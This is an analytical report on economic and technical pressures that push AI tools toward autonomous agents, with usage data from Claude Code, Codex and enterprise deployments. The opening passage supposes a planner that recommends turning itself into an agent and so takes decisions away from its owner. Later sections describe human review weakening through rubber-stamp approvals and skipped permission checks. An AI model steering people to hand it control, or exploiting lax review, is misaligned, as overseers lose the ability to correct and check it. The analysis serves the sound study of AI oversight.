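A commenter on the post objected that a tool with a finite task, such as making a million paperclips and stopping, would not need an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop puts no limit on what the plan contains. The commenter pointed out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give directions to Timbuktu. This is true, but Google Maps searches only among roads, so it could not propose turning itself into an agent. Armstrong's argument applies to planners that can consider any means to an end, including their own software.

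The argument also requires a scoring rule that gives no weight to the owner's interest in staying in control. A designer could subtract points for plans that hand over decisions, though someone would have to recognise plans that do so indirectly. Armstrong accepted that the argument so far holds only in a toy example, and that showing how well it extends to real systems would be a much longer project.

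The argument doesn't need the word "want" in the title. A planner that gives no weight to its own future could still rank "let the software do it" first because software is fast and cheap. The owner can refuse, but the recommendation may well be good advice by the owner's own standards, and refusing it would then mean accepting a worse result.

### How much prediction does alone

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes nearly the opposite view from Gwern about where intelligence comes from. Barak accepts that agents are useful and that companies will build them, but argues that training a model to predict static data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. On this view, GPT-3.5 consists of a huge predictor, which took 99.9% of the computing power, and a light adapter that makes it a useful chatbot. Barak calls the predictor an "intelligence forklift" because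 it supplies most of the intelligence for whatever developers attach to it, such as a program that trades shares.

Barak adds that nobody could train a model for 3.6 trillion steps if it had to act and wait for a reward at each one. At one second per reward, this would take about 114,000 years. A million copies working in parallel would cut it to six weeks, so the objection is weaker where a computer can simulate the task and check the result, as in Go or programming, but strong where the result comes from a clinical trial or a harvest.

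One critic replied that training a network on many difficult tasks gives it both goals and a good understanding of the world, and that developers can easily turn a predictor into an agent. The percentage is also limited evidence, because a stage of training can add more or less capability than its share of computing power suggests, and because Barak was describing a chatbot from before developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

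Researchers can now compare the two stages by using pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives some probability to "chocolate" as the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Over *n* tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

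where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every *p*ᵢ were 50%, the loss would be 0.69. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. If capability rises while the loss stays the same, better prediction is therefore not the cause.

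OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 provide such a case. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that the two had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because o3 also spends longer on each answer. But Gwern expected that learning to make choices such as when and how to use extra time would make systems more intelligent.

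The same pattern held for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI changed its tokenizer during this period, which may distort the comparison. Even so, these models differ so much in capability that Barak's "light adapter" poorly describes what happened after pretraining.

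*nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that capability scores began rising about twice as fast at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, caused both changes.

It is less clear that this training makes models more intelligent in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, some of the gain comes from practice at particular kinds of work. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same predictor further with equal computing power, one on prediction and the other on acting, and then compare them on questions unlike anything either copy was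 trained on.

### Faster progress in prediction during 2026

The figures from 2026 are more favourable to Barak. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models and argued that the other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

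Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The losses were measured on a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz reports one researcher's concern that the change in rate could be an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that it is.

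Better prediction and the breakthroughs in mathematics arrived together, which fits Pachocki's view that prediction is the source of the breakthroughs. However, the models behind them had also had reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from the published losses what the predictor would have achieved without it. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply the knowledge to a task. If he is right, a better predictor gains more from practice at acting, so neither stage contributes a fixed share of the improvement.

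gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that loss fell faster because OpenAI, after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If that is right, people improved the predictor in much the way Barak would expect. But Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining. If so, systems that had learned to act helped to make better predictors. Gwern foresaw this indirect route when he listed the design of networks among the choices that AI could take over.

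Anthropic provides stronger evidence for this route. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning. This would give AI-run research a smaller role, but would still attribute the improvement to training in which models act and receive rewards.

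### Gwern's forecast ten years later

Several of the 2016 predictions have come true, though often with people still making some of the choices.

| Gwern's expectation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Networks choose which parts of the input to concentrate on | Standard in large language models |
| Networks spend longer on harder problems | Common in reasoning models |
| Systems consult outside memory, software and the web | Common in agents and many chat products |
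| Training on rewards beats training on examples alone | True of leading models, which still begin with prediction |
| Systems choose their own training data | Partly true, with people designing much of the selection |
| AI helps to design AI | True, with a probable large effect at Anthropic |

The essay underestimated how much a system could learn from prediction before it acted. Gwern wrote that a tool could only give its best guess from a static data set, and that more data of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. GPT-3 learned from a static data set and became far more general than any system that had learned mainly by acting. Gwern did acknowledge that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, which is consistent with developers settling on training systems to predict first and practise acting afterwards.

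GPT-3 also changed Gwern's view of a different risk, that a tool might contain planning processes that behave like an agent. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern says this seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to be good at imitating agents. Nobody had trained GPT-3 to act, but it had learned from text by and about people who made plans to get what they wanted, and predicting the next word often meant working out what someone with a goal would do next.

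## Why competition pushes autonomy up, and how much users grant

The economic half of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is that companies have a reason to let a model act on its own, because a person who approves each step slows the work down. They would have this reason even if practice at acting added nothing to the model's intelligence. If this is right, more capable models lead to more autonomy, because the faster a model works, the larger the share of the total time spent waiting for people.

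### The person as the bottleneck

Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If human review takes a share *h* of a process and everything else becomes *k* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*]

Suppose an insurer takes 100 minutes to process a claim. Software assesses the claim for 80 minutes, then an employee reviews the result for 20. If the software becomes ten times faster, the claim takes 8 + 20 = 28 minutes, so the whole process is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the software were instant, the 20 minutes of review would remain, so the process could be at most five times faster.

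| Software becomes faster by | Whole process becomes faster by | Further gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 26 times |

Dropping the review saves 20 minutes in every row, but the advantage over a competitor that keeps it grows as the software gets faster. With the original software, an insurer without reviewers settles claims 1.25 times as fast as a rival with them. When both use software 100 times faster, it settles them 26 times as fast, which gives customers who want their money quickly a strong reason to switch.

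Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions, which would be a crippling disadvantage. People can also become a source of errors. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern reports that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

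Developers feel the same pressure from their customers. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one reason AI companies build agents is that users want them and investors are excited about them.

Amdahl's law gives companies a reason to reduce review, but much less reason to abolish it. If the insurer's employee reviews one claim in ten, the average claim takes 10 minutes with the faster software, a tenfold improvement on the original 100 minutes. With no review, the improvement would be 12.5-fold. The employee can also review one claim while the software works on others, so the software never has to wait. But someone who needs 20 minutes per claim can review only three an hour, so as the volume of claims grows, the insurer has to hire more reviewers or check a smaller share of them.

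### Errors that build up over a long task

Mistakes push autonomy down. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single failure spoils the result, the chance that *n* unchecked steps all succeed is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete ten steps about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, it would need to get 99.9% right.

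Regular checks greatly reduce the work an agent has to redo. If a person checks the work after every ten steps, spots any error and has the agent redo those ten, the agent needs about 111 steps on average to finish a 100-step task. If the person checks only at the end, and any error means starting again, the agent needs about 273.

Real projects show a similar benefit, though less clearly. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 changes that GitHub's Copilot agent proposed to public software projects between August and November 2025. In 58% of cases, nobody asked the agent for further work after its first attempt. Projects accepted 62% of these changes, compared with 78% of those where somebody did ask. Developers may only correct changes that are already promising, so their help may not explain the whole difference. Projects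 accepted the agent's change without anyone requesting a correction or adding code in only about 22% of all cases.

The formula underestimates how often agents succeed if they notice their own mistakes. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine errors in ten will complete 100 steps about 90% of the time. The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky. In METR's tests, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks and failed every time at another third. A company that can tell which tasks belong to the first group can let the agent do them unsupervised long before it is reliable in general.

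Office work may be uneven in the same way. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) analyses a log of real purchases and treats a step as suitable for automation only if it meets several conditions, including that what happens next is predictable enough. Many more single steps qualify than whole purchases, because a few unclear steps are enough to require a person. Changes to an approval were the hardest to predict, about as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely next steps.

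Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what an error would cost. Suppose a check takes $2 of an employee's time, one action in 100 is wrong, and the employee catches half of the errors. Checking pays only if an error costs more than $400. If the agent improves to one error in 1,000, that threshold rises to $4,000. Better models therefore weaken the case for checking reversible actions where an error would cost little, but a bank would still want someone to look at an irreversible transfer of $10 million.

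People may stay involved even where this calculation favours removing them, because a company may be liable for what its software does and some decisions legally require a qualified person. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to persist.

### What Claude Code's users allowed

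Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers a test of both arguments. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

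The fall could have happened without anyone giving Claude less freedom. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose existing users produce a million turns, so the top 0.1% is their longest thousand. If new users add another million turns, all short, the top 0.1% becomes the longest two thousand, and the threshold drops even though existing users haven't changed their behavior. Anthropic suggests this explanation, and also that people returned from their holidays with more tightly defined work.

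Experienced users gave Claude more autonomy than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in, which a new user who approves every command has little need to do.

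This makes it plausible that experienced users replace one kind of oversight with another, but the averages can't confirm it. The interruptions could come mostly from sessions where users still approved each action. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen, and some may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

The API data fit the bottleneck argument. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Compounding errors would be a reason to supervise complex tasks more, and some forms of supervision did increase in Claude Code. Users interrupted more often as tasks got harder, and Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

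The harm an error could do also seems to affect how much autonomy users grant. Only 0.8% of the API actions appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it often detected human involvement where there was none. Few kinds of action scored high on both autonomy and risk. On a scale from 1 to 10, routine system checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4.

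### Growth between model releases

Claude Code's longest turns lengthened fairly steadily, even between model releases. If capability alone determined their length, they would have jumped with each better model and stayed the same in between, so something else must have been changing too. Users may have come to trust Claude Code or given it more ambitious projects, and Anthropic was improving the product around the model.

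Capability could still have caused part of the steady growth. People need time to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement may show up gradually in their behaviour. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better results probably gave these users a good reason to step in less.

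Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a less smooth pattern among companies that use Jellyfish's software to track their engineers' work. In spring 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns ranged from about 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. With its successor, Opus 4.7, the cutoff rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. Jellyfish takes this as evidence that new models extend how long agents can run. But 90 minutes is within Opus 4.6's range, and when few people have adopted a model, a few unusually long turns can raise the cutoff substantially.

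A long turn may also contain little work. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another that only checked something every ten minutes. Jellyfish's figures include this waiting time, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

### More ambitious requests, with people still planning

Data from OpenAI show that users of Codex, its coding agent, quickly began to request longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks users requested. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Users making more requests could explain part of this increase, but the number of requests per user would have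 had to grow roughly 14-fold to explain all of it.

A user can ask for a day's work and still approve every command, so the amount of work requested doesn't show how much autonomy the user grants. Running time is a closer measure of autonomy, and it varies greatly between users. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours in a day, which requires running several agents at once. Outside OpenAI, the median user ran agents only intermittently, and about two-thirds of users never had two working at the same time during the week studied.

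Johnston and colleagues point out that if adoption depended only on the model's capability, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, receive training and work for a company that encourages delegation. Their heavy use therefore supports the view that circumstances matter as well as capability, though it doesn't show how much is due to trust and how much to their usage being free.

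Users have also delegated execution more than planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do (planning), while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it (execution). Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it controlled the planning and about eight when the user controlled the execution, so handing over planning tends to go with giving an agent more unsupervised work.

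Each prompt led to about 12 actions in expert sessions and five in novice ones. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the users' work and the models they used. After adjusting for such factors, Anthropic found 9% more actions per prompt with each step up a five-level expertise scale, or about 41% more at the highest level than at the lowest.

An independent survey also found large differences between people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers in August and September how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The remaining 70% may reflect how each developer treats particular activities, and measurement error. Most of these developers used the same few products,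 so people with similar tools may grant them very different amounts of autonomy.

### Approving without looking

An approval step can also give a misleading picture of how much control people have. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to individual commands.

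Wu and colleagues found more direct signs of inattention. Of the developers they surveyed, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. The share was not significantly lower among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, at 61%. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. Volume is part of the problem, since 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. Review is the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes, but reviewers seem to have sped up by looking less carefully.

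Agents may not cause all hasty code review. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects without agents.

If reviewers approve everything, an agent's real autonomy is higher than its settings indicate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also suggests inserting faulty proposals to test whether reviewers notice them. The software would block these proposals before they could do harm.

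Anthropic responded by changing the default. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check, instead of the user, decides whether most actions may proceed. Before the change, 25% of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. Enterprise customers at first had to opt in to the new mode so that their administrators had time to review it, as one would expect if organisations with more to lose are slower to stop having people approve actions. The new default also makes later usage figures harder to interpret, because a rise in automatic approval may show only that users kept the default.

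### Which users are missing

Most of the large data sets come from companies that sell the agents, because only they can see millions of sessions. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit commercially if customers conclude that it is safe to delegate more. Their figures still probably understate autonomy in one respect, because Anthropic's study of expertise and OpenAI's running times leave out non-interactive use, such as scripts that start an agent with nobody present. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity.

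The data have other gaps. OpenAI's estimates of task length come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let the company train on their data, so they don't cover businesses. Anthropic sees only single actions through its API and cannot link them into sessions or tell whether a customer's employee checks the result afterwards. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users of coding agents, which excludes anyone who tried one and gave up.

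Software also dominates all these sources. It accounts for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's API data and almost all use of Claude Code. Programmers can run tests and undo most mistakes, so they can check an agent's work more easily than a lawyer or a doctor can. Autonomy may therefore grow more slowly in law and medicine, even with equally capable models.

### Whether permission has caught up with ability

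In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours, but only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's figure measures task difficulty rather than how long the model runs.

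The comparison also depends on how much failure a user will accept. Suppose the risk of a fatal error is the same for every minute of human work that a task contains. An agent that completes five-hour tasks 50% of the time would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes, because

5 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 4.3 minutes

Under the same assumption, an agent that succeeds half the time at a 40-hour task would succeed 99% of the time at a task of about 35 minutes. Real agents won't follow this rule exactly, and nobody knows the task length at which they are actually 99% reliable. METR (2026) estimates that measuring this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. But the calculation shows that a user who checks in every few minutes may be responding sensibly to the risk of failure, even if the model can sometimes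 do a day's work alone.

Users granted much more autonomy during 2026, but the available data don't show that they caught up with what models can do. In May, three-quarters of the individual Codex users in OpenAI's sample did not request a full day's work in any single prompt. Models were also becoming more capable, and METR's 50% time horizon reached about a working week by November. Some developers, though, may be granting more autonomy than is wise, because they skip all permission checks or approve commands without reading them.

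Companies may have become more cautious about autonomous agents in the summer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organisations that deploy them. In July, 75% either allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. A drop this large in one month may partly reflect who answered, and the question combines what companies do with what they plan to do.

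Many developers would want more than better reliability before granting agents more autonomy. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them, more than half of the answers called for firm limits on agents, visibility into their actions or ways to undo their mistakes.

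## What buyers choose: narrow autonomous agents or general assistants

Businesses can buy AI products that do one job or assistants that help with almost anything, and their choices affect whether autonomy and generality rise together. If they mostly buy single-job products and let them run alone, demand will favor systems that are autonomous without being general. Autonomy and generality will increase in the same product if businesses prefer general assistants and then give them more freedom.

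### What each kind of product costs

A narrow agent is easier to test because it meets fewer kinds of case. Suppose an insurer wants to be 95% sure that an agent makes mistakes in fewer than 1% of cases on one kind of claim. It needs about 300 test cases without a mistake, because an agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An agent that handles three kinds of claim therefore needs about 900 tests. A general assistant that might face a thousand kinds of request would need about 300,000, and the insurer probably couldn't list all those kinds in advance. The narrow agent also needs access to fewer of the company's systems, and anyone who insured it against errors could estimate the losses from thousands of similar transactions.

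A general assistant costs less for each additional use. Suppose the insurer would pay $200,000 to build and test a narrow agent for each task, or $500,000 to introduce a general assistant and another $50,000 to set it up for each task. For *n* tasks, the costs are

narrow agents: 200,000*n*

general assistant: 500,000 + 50,000*n*

The two costs are equal when *n* is about 3.3, so the general assistant is cheaper from the fourth task onwards. A high number of cases can reverse this. If the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and each mistake costs $200, a narrow agent that makes one fewer mistake per hundred claims saves $200,000 a year and pays for itself in twelve months. A narrow agent for a task that comes up twice a month would never pay for itself. A sensible company might therefore buy a narrow agent for its busiest process and a general assistant for everything else.

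General assistants can also be cheap to try. Employers pay under $75 a month on average for each user of Anthropic's enterprise product who doesn't write code, according to the S-1 the company filed before going public (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At that rate, a team of 20 would cost less than $18,000 a year, so a company can use the assistant for small jobs that would never justify a separate project. But such low spending also suggests that most of these employees were not yet giving the assistant large amounts of work.

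### How far businesses let their agents run

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed people who build them (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of 306 survey responses, 86 described agents in regular use or in a pilot. Among the 60 that gave a number of steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. The 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if the sample were random, and respondents came largely from events in Berkeley, an online course and professional networks.

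The interviews help explain the low numbers. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a fixed workflow, in which engineers set the order of the tasks beforehand. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. It completes each task by itself but cannot choose a different objective. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it confined the agent to an isolated environment with strict automated checks. The teams limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs took time.

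Most of these agents were therefore narrow but not very autonomous, and engineers had already done much of the planning. Waymo's taxi is also narrow, but it gets feedback almost immediately, while the team behind the insurance agent learns about some errors only later, from a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Narrowness makes it easier for an agent to work unsupervised, but it doesn't provide a quick way to check the result.

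Step count is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because an agent can settle an entire claim in four steps, while a hundred steps may finish only a small part of a software project. Even so, Claude Code, a much broader product, ran at least as long between human messages. Anthropic found that in sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things and models improved between them. The teams that Pan and colleagues studied named no models more advanced than Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so businesses may have relaxed some of the limits since then.

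### Delegation in chat and through the API

The largest published study of a general assistant, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, covers consumers. Written with the Harvard economist David Deming, it analysed 1.5 million conversations at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. According to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to perform a task, and 11% expressed something without asking for either. Among messages about work, 56% asked the model to perform a task.

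Asking a model to do something is a weak form of delegation. The study counts a request to rewrite an email as "doing", although the user reads the result and decides whether to send it. The study therefore shows that people want finished work from a general assistant, but not that they want the assistant to act alone.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, separates automation, in which the user hands over a task, from augmentation, in which the user learns, works on the task with Claude or gets feedback. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77% of businesses' use of its API as automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat product. In the January 2026 edition, augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai. Automation still dominated the API, which Anthropic expected because programs use the API more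 than people do.

Anthropic (2026) reports another small shift towards augmentation in data from 5 to 12 February 2026, both on Claude.ai and through the API. PPC Land says that augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 52% to 53%, but that automation through the API fell sharply, which is hard to reconcile with the slight change Anthropic describes. Neither account suggests that chat users were steadily delegating more of their work during these months.

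A high share of automation in the API figures is compatible with low autonomy and low efficacy, even though the figures seem to fit the idea that businesses want narrow autonomy. A company usually connects to an API to automate something specific. PPC Land gives the example of programs that monitor market positions and propose investments to traders, with little human involvement in each exchange. But a program that sends Claude a thousand product descriptions to translate would also count as automation, because no person takes part in each exchange, even though Claude only returns text.

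The June 2026 edition comes closer to measuring autonomy, because Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than two broader products, ordinary chat and Cowork (an agent for office work), and scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work within the same kind of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

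Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's stronger Opus models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used a Sonnet model. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. People who like to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code, which could explain part of the gap. Users gave the product that Anthropic sells for one profession more freedom than they gave its general assistants, even for writing articles.

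### Software engineering

Buyers have paid most visibly for autonomous work in software engineering. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that a year later Claude Code's sales had passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion, and the analyst interviewed there considered it the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth. OpenAI's Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, over six times as many as when its desktop app came out in February, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

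Counting users understates how much work these agents do. Johnston and colleagues found that in June 2026 fewer than 1% of active individual users of OpenAI's products used Codex, but Codex wrote 16.5% of the output tokens. Among users in organisations, 17.3% used Codex and it wrote 63.3%. The average individual Codex user therefore got at least 20 times as much output from Codex as the average user got from ChatGPT, and in organisations the ratio was about ten. (Output includes the commands an agent writes as it works, so twenty times the text is not twenty times the value.)

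People increasingly use coding agents for work other than coding. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent writing documents or analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. An agent that can edit files and run commands can write a sales report almost as easily as a program, so its makers did not have to design a separate product for each profession.

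OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes the same spread among its business customers. Between February and the report's publication, weekly users of Codex grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. These multiples exaggerate the change because legal and sales started with few users. Nearly three quarters of the messages to OpenAI's agents were still for coding or operating software systems or agents.

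The companies have since combined their products. Rijo reports that Anthropic began to merge Cowork with Claude.ai in September 2026, so users can move from a simple question to a multi-step task in one conversation. OpenAI had already put its coding agent into ChatGPT Work. Even before that, the products' uses overlapped. In one week of June 2026, 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT and 60.3% of turns in Codex used an outside tool.

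In this market, a fairly specialised product became highly autonomous first and broadened afterwards. That order makes sense because code is easier to check than most other work. But coding agents are a poor example of a specialist product competing successfully with a general model, because the companies that sell the leading ones also make the models. Cursor, a code editor from a separate company, would be a better test. The only evidence here of how it fared is a remark in EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* that SpaceX was looking to strengthen its own offering with Cursor. SpaceX evidently thought the specialised product was worth having, but that tells us little about whether Cursor could have kept its customers on its own.

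### Customer service

Agents that deal with customers have had much less freedom. Pan and colleagues report that teams gave these agents particularly restricted workflows, in which the agent could search only certain collections of documents, followed a fixed sequence of actions and needed a person's approval at critical steps. Agents for outside clients usually had the most detailed instructions, some longer than 10,000 tokens, because they needed many rules about what to avoid. In most cases the agent helped an employee, who checked its answer.

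Two of the 20 teams built voice agents, which have to reply as quickly as a person would in conversation, so the company has to set the agents' limits beforehand, as in high-frequency trading. Response time also affects the choice of model. Of the four teams with a firm limit on response time, three trained a model further for their own purposes, compared with only six of all 20 teams. The fourth saved time with techniques such as storing earlier results for reuse.

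Specialised sellers can offer customisation that a general assistant lacks. One voice-agent team provided separate tools and local dialogue for each client, and found that no standard test could cover all the versions. A business replacing such an agent with a general assistant would have to connect the assistant to the same tools, rewrite the dialogue and make the assistant respond fast enough for a phone call.

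Specialised customer-service agents were therefore still doing useful work in late 2025, but Pan and colleagues studied how teams built their agents, not which sellers gained customers. A handful of cases also can't show whether these agents kept their advantage in 2026 as general models became faster and better at using tools.

The available evidence suggests that customer-service agents have had less freedom than coding agents, even though their task is narrower, so buyers must care about more than narrowness. The difference is mainly that software is easier to check. A programmer can run the tests again after a bad change, whereas a customer who has received the wrong refund or a rude answer may leave.

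### Whether narrow purchases pay for general models

Businesses do buy restricted products, so autonomy and generality need not rise together in the products they use. But the same purchases could still help pay for systems that are both highly autonomous and general. Most of the agents in the AI Agent Index run on three families of general models. Similarly, 17 of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews used proprietary models, and 14 did not adjust the model's parameters. They made a general model narrow through instructions, a fixed workflow and limited access.

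These products take more work to build than the label "thin layers" suggests. Seventeen of the teams wrote their own software around the model, and some spent months collecting and labelling test examples. A new model can also break an agent whose instructions were written for the old one, so one team ran both side by side. A narrow product may be expensive to build and still depend entirely on a general model.

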